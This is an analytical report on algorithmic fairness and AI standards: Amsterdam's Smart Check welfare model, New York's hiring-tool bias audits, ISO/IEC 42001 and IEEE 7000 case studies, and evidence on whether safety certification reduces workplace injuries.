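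This worked on the test data. The model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened after the reweighting. The city did not check for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Neither side effect was mathematically inevitable, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. But the team had adjusted the data for only one characteristic and one measure,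 so the method did not prevent other gaps from widening.

De Zwart had warned the city about a similar problem. He argued that a model that treated migrants fairly on average could still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to find.

### The pilot of 2023

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, but started in April according to the city's accounts. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

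The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first test. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives had fallen, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. This disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Any comparison with earlier periods may partly reflect a change in who applied.

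The bias results may also be inconclusive. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.3-point difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.9 points, so chance alone could plausibly explain it. The actual rates may have been different, but a pilot of this size probably could not confirm or rule out a moderate bias.

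In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required certainty that there was no unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said this could not be "definitely" shown. The staff wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. More data would have reduced the uncertainty, but testing could not have eliminated it for every group, as the city's condition required.

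### Faults that engineering could have fixed

The threshold was probably set too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data will overestimate risk. If a score of 0.56 is correct for a population in which half the cases are worth investigating, it corresponds to a probability of only about 9% in a population in which 7% are. The team could have reduced the number of people flagged by recalculating the scores or raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, but finds the reversal of the nationality bias harder to explain.

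The reversal may reflect a change in how staff judged applications. At each stage, a flag counted as wrong if city staff decided that the application hadn't needed investigating. If the staff who judged applications in the pilot were more willing to clear Dutch applicants than the earlier experts had been, the model would appear to have become biased against Dutch applicants even if its scores had not changed. Having two employees independently judge a sample of cases, without seeing the applicant's nationality, would have helped test this.

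When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were substantively the same. This is the clearest point in the case where a technical standard could have helped, because an auditor could find such a fault, and requirements to record where data came from and how staff prepared them might have prevented it.

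The public documentation had a similar weakness. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and assessing applications better than staff, which is what the city believed before the pilot. It does not report the pilot's results.

### Choices that more testing would not settle

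Even with a better threshold and better records, the city would still have had to decide which groups to compare, and whether to protect everyone who applies or only those who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a voluntary guideline on profiling algorithms that makes a different choice from Amsterdam's. It was written over more than a year with 35 organisations. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) explains that the guideline's minimum requirements include demographic parity, or roughly equal selection rates across groups. An organisation whose algorithm departs from this significantly must justify the difference or revise its approach.

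Smart Check's first model, which flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, would have needed such a justification. The reweighted model might have needed one too, because equal false positive shares don't imply equal selection rates. The two approaches are compatible because a deviation is a warning under the guideline, but a developer who follows only one could miss what the other would detect. TNO, a research institute that helped write the guideline, acknowledges that the guideline does not guarantee non-discrimination.

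Some critics object to Smart Check's purpose. De Zwart doubted that a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Van Trigt adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work. If these critics are right, even a perfectly balanced Smart Check would have been a mistake. City council member Elisabeth IJmker complained that she and her colleagues learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, when they could no longer do much about questions she regarded as political.

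The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it had hoped would save €2.4 million a year. IJmker and some colleagues wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to welfare recipients.

### Careful process and ISO conformity

Amsterdam followed ethics guidelines but was not certified to an ISO standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, a few weeks after the city decided to stop the project, and the standards on bias and data quality followed in 2024. The case does not disprove the claim that conforming to a standard guarantees an ethical outcome, because the system never had to conform to one.

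The trial is still relevant because the city took many of the steps that ISO standards require. It assessed the effects on people, consulted those affected, examined its data for bias, documented its choices and monitored the results. Even so, it could not show that the model met the city's own definition of fairness. A defender of ISO standards would have to explain which additional requirement would have changed the outcome. Better record-keeping and an independent audit are plausible candidates, but it is not clear that either would have prevented the reversal in the pilot.

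A more favourable reading of the same events is that careful process worked as it should, by exposing a harmful system while it had affected few people. The bias tests revealed a serious problem before the model affected anyone, the pilot revealed another after a few months, and the city then stopped the project. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

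This is reasonable evidence that such a process can limit harm. It doesn't show how often the process will do so, because a city that volunteers for such scrutiny may be unusually willing to act on bad results. Groot Wassink was also under political pressure, and said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. A company that had sold the model to 20 cities might have made a different decision based on the same results.

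Amsterdam disclosed its code and documentation as soon as the journalists requested them, whereas their similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year. This openness also let outsiders calculate measures that the city had not chosen and discover the effect on parents.

Bias remained in the welfare office after the city stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model repeats the same mistakes across every application, but this also makes them easier to measure.

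The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, describes the city's existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the welfare office doesn't ask about or record religion or origin. None of these measures shows whether caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more than others, and the lack of data on religion and origin makes that harder to find out.

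## Studies of standards and mandated audits in use

Amsterdam tested its welfare model voluntarily and stopped when it couldn't show that the model was fair. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Researchers have also studied organisations that voluntarily applied IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 or an assessment catalogue.

### A law that prescribes a calculation

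New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) resembles a technical standard because it specifies what an independent auditor must calculate. An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website and notified candidates about the tool.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

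The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. The loan example used the same calculation for approval rates.

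Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.40 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching the law. The employer would still have to obey general discrimination law, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published figure. Unlike Local Law 144, ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires developers to set and justify a tolerance in advance, but it doesn't require them to publish the results.

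Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss a large gap among the candidates the employer selects. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. But the employer may interview only the top 100, who could be 70 men and 30 women. The ratio of interview rates would then be 0.43, while the audited ratio would still be 0.92.

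### What employers published

In 2024 Wright and colleagues reported on a search for audits produced under the law. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, Wright's team found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools that an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", and because of it they didn't conclude that all the other employers were breaking the law.

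Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, although the law would not cover all such software.

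Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a report contains about 30 ratios on average, so even 4% is about one per report. With that many comparisons, a single low ratio may also reflect a very small group. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

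Several of the audits contained little information about how the tool treated real applicants. The law allows auditors to use invented "test data" if an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could have detected bias in the tool.

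Audits based on real applicants could also fail to show how a tool performed at a particular employer, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Four employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers often couldn't tell how many of the applicants in an audit had applied to the employer that posted it. Since employers choose their own cut-offs, a tool could have an acceptable ratio across the pool and a poor one at a single employer.

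The audits also had gaps in their demographic data, with 83% lacking information about the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, there might be 50 more applicants who didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, women would have the higher selection rate, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst-case reasoning to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

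An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A standard that fixes a formula may therefore still not produce comparable numbers.

Some companies made the results look much stronger than they were. One audit that used only test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" its criteria even though demographic data was missing for the great majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

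Still, the law has given outsiders published audits to check. Without it, researchers would probably not have known that large companies were using tools with impact ratios below 0.8, or that some audits relied on random numbers. Gerchick and colleagues studied published audits, not hiring decisions, so their work can't show whether the law has made hiring fairer.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

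The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

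Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The Comptroller found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, while the department found one. One company may account for several of the 17, and they are only potential violations, so they don't mean that 17 companies broke the law. But the gap is large for two public bodies that examined the same companies. It arose partly because the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A more careful review might have come closer to the Comptroller's count, but the disagreement among auditors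 about the impact ratio suggests that some differences would have remained.

The 32 companies are also a favourable sample because they had at least tried to comply. They came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. The comparison excluded employers that had posted nothing, and the department relied mainly on complaints to find them. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

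The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The low number of complaints is weak evidence against widespread non-compliance, given what happened to the test calls. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools, but it declined to search proactively for non-compliant employers or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations. An employer that posts nothing may therefore face less scrutiny than one that posts a flawed audit, even though fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

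### Certifying one's own system

An organisation that assesses itself has access to its own code and data, which New York's outside readers lacked. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried self-assessment on software that infers emotions from faces. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression.

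Autischer and colleagues used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. Assessors use it much like a technical standard, but it isn't one because no standards body has approved it by consensus. It covers six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Autischer and colleagues had found that other subjects also carried a medium risk, but they assessed only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time.

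In an earlier assessment, the same group relied on documents and could only list the system's faults, because nobody maintained the software any longer. This time they rebuilt the system, tested it, improved it and assessed it again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its predictions | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
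| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |

The second and third rows show a fault that did not appear in the documents and could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. With four possible emotions, a model that could not tell which was right would give each a probability of 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads the probabilities, would be ln 4, or 1.386. The original model's entropy was only slightly lower, although it picked the right emotion more than half the time.

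While working through the questions on fairness, the team also discovered that the original training data had no labels for gender, race or age, so nobody could compare the system's accuracy between groups. The team used another program, FairFace, to estimate these characteristics from the images. They could then measure gaps in accuracy, although any errors in FairFace's estimates would carry over into the fairness results.

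The improved version was right for 69.8% of female and 66.2% of male faces. It was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of African-American people, and the team judged these gaps acceptable. It was right for only 45.6% of people aged 70 or over, more than 22 percentage points below the younger groups.

Autischer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for fairness and reliability. Its overall accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and they had documented the results for each group. They explained that they couldn't find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and that this problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This seems reasonable for an artwork, but the same people built the system, decided which gaps were acceptable without involving older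 visitors, and judged whether it met the criteria.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the catalogue. The new model had additional training images and more than 170 times as many parameters, changes a competent team might have made without a questionnaire. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of images. The rise in confidence isn't clearly an improvement. If the 78.7% confidence and 68.2% accuracy describe the same predictions, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

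The catalogue called for information about demographic groups, which the team discovered didn't exist and then obtained. This is the stronger evidence for the catalogue, and it is a good reason to think that a structured assessment can reveal gaps, at least when the assessors want to find them.

The assessors couldn't determine whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and completing it doesn't replace the Act's conformity assessment. A provider would also need a quality management system and monitoring after sale, and would have to check that its intended use was legal. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes, so software that could be lawful in a gallery could be illegal in an office, even with the same scores.

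### What European practitioners report

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products, from data labellers to managers. To encourage honest answers, the researchers asked about daily work on data and did not ask whether anyone had broken the rules.

| Question | Most common answers |
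|---|---|
| What do you do about data quality? | Fill in missing values (66%), match data to the project's goals (54%), verify accuracy and reliability (50%) |
| Which problems do you face? | Missing values (43%), lack of documentation (41%), privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%), biased data (30%) |
| Why do you deal with these problems? | Effect on the model's performance (68%) |

These answers suggest that teams spend much of their effort on faults that a completeness score would detect. This is understandable, because missing values can stop a model from working, which everyone on the team will notice. The experiments on public datasets found that wrong labels can do more harm to one group while overall performance still looks good, so a team motivated mainly by performance may have little reason to look for them.

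Documentation is the second most common problem, although it is what ISO/IEC 42001 requires most often. A standard could help by making someone responsible for the records, but it could also encourage people to write them just before an audit. Wang and colleagues warn that reconstructing documentation afterwards is costly and often leaves gaps, and recommend software that records the information as people work.

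Responsibility seems to be unclear in other areas too. Half of the respondents whose teams handle personal data knew about privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for hiding people's identities, but only 41% of those who knew about them felt responsible for using them. People who worked with their company's legal team were familiar with 3.8 aspects of data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. Wang and colleagues see this as a benefit of collaboration, but the difference may also arise because companies in heavily regulated industries probably have both more lawyers and more staff who already know the rules.

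Such comparisons can mislead. In the survey, respondents who took steps to represent groups fairly were much more likely to report problems with biased data (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues suggest that teams adopt such measures where the problem is already visible or severe, which is more plausible than the measures causing bias. Teams that never check for bias also have little to report.

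A survey comparing certified and uncertified companies would have the same problem. The certified ones might report more incidents because they had begun to record them.

The sample has other limits. Wang and colleagues sent the survey to their professional contacts, asked them to forward it, and posted it in online communities, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Nearly 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Recruitment began in November 2024, before the AI Act's rules on data applied and in the year most of the ISO/IEC data-quality series appeared. The results are a useful baseline for later surveys, but they were collected too early to show the effect of the Act's data rules or the new standards.

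### IEEE 7000 and ordinary product planning

Most of those practitioners start work after someone has decided what to build. IEEE 7000 applies earlier, when a team is still deciding what a product should do and whom it might harm. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, write that researchers have tested the method behind the standard in various case studies. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) presents one of four such trials, at a start-up that offered medical consultations by video chat, as a proof of concept. The case can show that a real company is able to follow the process, but without a second start-up that planned the same service in the usual way, it can't show whether the process led to a better result.

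Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared product roadmapping with IEEE 7000's ethical perspectives in a study of 71 students on a master's programme in information systems. Each student worked on one of three products: an app for bike couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first drew up a product roadmap, a common planning tool that lists future features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. They then considered the same product from the standard's three ethical perspectives.

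The ethical questions produced more than three times as many ideas connected to a value, such as privacy or friendship. The ideas were also more varied and original, and covered possible harms to a wider range of people. For the courier app, a roadmap might focus on faster deliveries, while a question about harms would more naturally lead to the couriers' safety in traffic.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison was uneven. The students answered one set of questions for the roadmap and three for the ethical analysis. If each set had produced the same number of new ideas, the ethical analysis would have yielded three times as many from the extra questions alone. The students also did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the ethical questions.

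The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student mentioned it, which worked against the ethical questions. A student who wrote "privacy" in the roadmap, for example, got no credit for repeating it later. A fairer test would give a second group three more rounds of ordinary planning and compare what the two groups added.

Bednar and Spiekermann measured ideas, and most ideas never become features. A company could list couriers' safety as a value, rank it below speed, and release an app that pushed couriers to ride through red lights. The students didn't have to persuade managers or stay within a budget. Spiekermann helped develop the method, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Even so, a team can't protect people it has never thought about, and the experiment gives some reason to believe that the questions in IEEE 7000 help teams think about more of them.

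### One company applies ISO/IEC 42001

TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, has described its work in the UK towards ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work for the company, describes an assistant that uses language models to answer employees' questions from internal documents and program code.

The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, and other subjects. It compared them with ISO/IEC 42001 and found that much of the structure was in place, but three areas needed more attention. To address risks specific to AI, staff began to collect research papers on them in a database that employees could search. For monitoring, they built a system to count messages and users and to measure response times. For continuous improvement, they interviewed 24 members of the IT department.

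In the interviews, 16 people liked how the assistant found company documents, while 13 wanted more technical detail, especially about programs in an old language with little documentation. Eight raised concerns, including job security, distrust of AI and the possible disclosure of clients' information. The company used this feedback to plan improvements.

The monitoring system mostly measured how much people used the assistant. It recorded more than 500 prompts in the first two months and more than 250 in the next two, but these numbers don't show how often the answers were wrong or whether an employee saw a document she shouldn't have. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the usage figures as a starting point for measures of performance and safety. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose what to monitor, and usage is easy to count, so other companies may well start by measuring usage too.

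In fairness to the company, an internal search assistant poses much less danger than a tool that decides who gets a loan, and the work was still under way. The account also wrongly calls ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, although the European Commission decided against using it for the AI Act. Customers who see a certificate will probably make the same mistake, since even a team that has studied the subject closely did.

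### The Cruise accident and an invented robot company

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath it. The taxi had lost track of where she was, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators later criticised how Cruise had reported the accident.

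Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, used the public record of this accident to try out a new way of presenting ISO/IEC 42001 audits. They broke the standard's requirements into 159 questions. For each question, their method gives the usual verdict of conformity or nonconformity, along with a score for how well established the practice is, the part of the system it concerns, the level the risk calls for, and a recommended action.

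The public record was detailed enough to answer only 51 of the questions, and 50 of those answers were findings of nonconformity. One finding concerned how Cruise communicated about the accident, and another concerned the software that made the car pull over. An ordinary audit would list both as major nonconformities. The fuller version also assigns the first to management and the second to the car's decision-making, so that different people can deal with them.

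The figure of 50 out of 51 is weak evidence about Cruise's management as a whole, as Surve and colleagues acknowledge, because accident investigators record failures and rarely mention what worked. The researchers also assessed the evidence knowing what had gone wrong, and ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist until two months after the accident, so the analysis can't show whether an audit would have prevented it. A better test would be to give auditors the company's records from before the accident, without telling them what happened next, and see whether they questioned the pull-over manoeuvre.

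Surve and colleagues compared the two kinds of verdict across all 159 questions using an invented company, Meridian Robotics, whose policies and records they wrote themselves. Meridian has well-tested emergency stops, but it doesn't monitor how its AI models perform in use, and its management system leaves out the network that carries stop commands. It conformed on 143 questions (89.9%). Only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) reached the researchers' "high assurance" category, which depends on scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system.

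These percentages don't describe any real company, and the second depends on how the researchers defined high assurance. Under four other definitions, the share with high assurance ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Meridian might not have received a certificate despite its score of 89.9%, because it had seven major nonconformities, which a certifier would normally require a company to correct first.

The example is more useful for showing how a percentage can mislead. The researchers classed 127 of the 159 questions as governance, which leaves 32 for the robots, their software and the people who supervise them. A company with excellent paperwork and a dangerous robot could therefore score very well. The major nonconformities would indicate the danger, but a customer who saw only the total would miss them.

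Neither the Cruise analysis nor the TVS account measures whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 changes what AI systems do. Measuring this would require running the same tests on companies' systems before and after certification, and on the systems of similar companies that didn't seek a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of which organisations use which AI standards, so recruiting these companies would be difficult.

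### When better compliance makes the numbers worse

New York could provide some of the data for such a comparison if it enforced its law more strictly, but the results could be misleading. At present, employers with poor impact ratios have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Suppose 30 employers publish audits, and 10% of their ratios are below 0.8. The city then gets 70 more to publish, and 20% of theirs are below 0.8. If each employer reports the same number of ratios, the overall share below 0.8 rises from 10% to 17%, although no tool has changed. Someone who compared only the overall shares could wrongly conclude that hiring had become less fair.

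The solution is to follow the same tools over time, which is currently very hard. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 to a report for 2024, and without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed in between. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format, with the tool's version and the dates of the data.

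With an archive, researchers could see whether a tool's impact ratio improves after its first audit. They still wouldn't know who got the job, because a recruiter may reject people the tool advances. To find out, they would need employers' hiring records, including those from the years before the law took effect.

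## The record of certification in safety, environment and labour

Nobody can yet say whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 treat people better, partly because the standard dates only from December 2023. Other management system standards have a much longer record. Companies have used ISO 14001, on environmental management, since 1996, and OHSAS 18001, on health and safety at work, since 1999. The very similar ISO 45001 has since replaced OHSAS 18001.

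Like the AI standard, both set requirements for a company's procedures but no threshold for its results. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, acknowledged in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA, that a company can hold a safety certificate without reaching any particular level of safety. BSI, which published OHSAS 18001, wrote that the standard "does not itself make promises". Studies of these standards therefore test fairly directly whether required procedures make good outcomes more likely.

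### Comparing like with like

Suppose certified warehouses average 28 injuries a year and uncertified ones average 45. Certification may have prevented 17 injuries a year per warehouse, or safer warehouses may have been more likely to apply. This selection effect is reversed if warehouses with many accidents seek certificates to reassure their customers, and certification may then look useless or even harmful although it helps.

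Researchers often use two methods to account for existing differences between certified and uncertified workplaces. In matching, they pair each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one. They often choose the pairs by propensity score, the estimated probability that a workplace would seek certification, given features such as its industry, size and past injuries. In difference-in-differences, they compare how much each group changed over the same period.

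| Injuries per warehouse per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Uncertified | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The certified warehouses were already safer, so the gap of 17 injuries between them and the uncertified warehouses overstates the effect of certification. Their own improvement of 12 also overstates it, because injuries fell by 5 at the uncertified warehouses too, perhaps thanks to better forklifts. Subtracting that fall leaves an estimated effect of 7 fewer injuries per warehouse. Without certification, these warehouses would have had about 35 injuries each instead of 28, so the estimated reduction is 20%.

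The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. If a new manager replaced the dangerous machinery and applied for a certificate in the same year, the estimated effect of the certificate would include the benefit of replacing the machinery.

### Injuries at American workplaces

The best evidence in favour of these standards comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which applied both methods to US data for 1995 to 2016. According to LRQA, ten large certifiers gave the researchers the name, address and certification date of every US site they had certified to OHSAS 18001, just over 1,300 in all. The injury figures came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year. Private employers who are surveyed must respond by law, so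 the study didn't depend on managers' opinions of their own safety systems.

The comparison itself covered fewer sites, roughly 300 according to BSI's *Management standards and certification*, a certifier's report on the research. The number was probably smaller because the survey reaches only a sample of workplaces each year, and the researchers needed figures from both before and after certification.

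Certified workplaces were safer to begin with. According to LRQA's description of an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of becoming certified within two years by 21%, and each case serious enough to cause lost working time lowered them by 36%.

Certification then seems to have made these workplaces safer still. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that it cut total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. The earlier version also found 19% fewer cases involving time away from work, but the evidence on the most severe cases was imprecise.

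For a customer choosing between suppliers, an OHSAS 18001 certificate was on average a useful sign of workplace safety. The certifier Bureau Veritas concluded that the boost to a certified company's image is "more than warranted". That is reasonable for certified companies as a group, but a particular certified factory may still be dangerous, and a customer can't tell which one from the average.

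The injury figures are also incomplete. Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, cited the Bureau's own estimate that its survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. If a group of sites had 100 injuries a year both before and after certification, but recorded 60 before and 48 after, the statistics would show a 20% reduction although nobody was safer. The figures could also understate an improvement, since a new safety system may lead staff to report injuries they used to ignore. There is no particular sign that under-reporting explains the American result, but a company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to record fewer injuries.

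Certifiers have publicised the study. BSI wrote that it could "conclusively prove" the benefits of a safety standard, which is too strong a claim for one study of a few hundred sites in one country. Cottam was more careful and pointed out that the research doesn't show what certified companies changed about how people worked. Without knowing that, it is hard to predict whether a standard on another subject would have a similar effect.

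### Safety certificates in Spain and Iran

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified, and found only a loose connection between certification and safety.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all firms | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all firms | 0.80 | 1.27 |
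| Fatal, all firms | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, building firms | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, building firms | 0.64 | 5.33 |

Of the three differences for all firms, only the one in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms had the higher rate. But this difference rests on very few deaths. The figures average each firm's rate, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as a rate of 100 per 1,000. About 11 such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce the whole figure.

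The selection effect in Spain appears to run the opposite way from the American one. Across 51 branches of the economy, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more frequent. About 45% of the building firms were certified, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries are under more pressure to look responsible.

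The two findings are compatible. Builders may seek certificates more often than schools do, and safer builders may seek them more often than dangerous ones. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since certified builders had far fewer accidents than other builders. But the certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. After the researchers adjusted for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents but did not clearly have fewer serious ones.

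The Spanish data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether firms improved after certification. The certification figures may also be unreliable. More than a third of the firms had a certificate, which seems high when over a quarter had fewer than ten employees. Interviewers checked managers' answers against other records only where possible, and some managers may have confused having a safety system with having a certified one.

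A much smaller study shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in Iran from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, the average annual injury rate fell from 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. The rate hardly changed at the other two certified companies.

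At the one company that succeeded, the injury rate had already more than halved by the year it received its certificate, falling from 20.3 injuries per 100 employees in 1999 to 18.5 in 2000, 15.9 in 2001 and 9.4 in 2002. Much of the later decline might therefore have happened without certification. Preparing for certification may have caused some of the early improvement, but its effect can't be separated from other causes in these figures.

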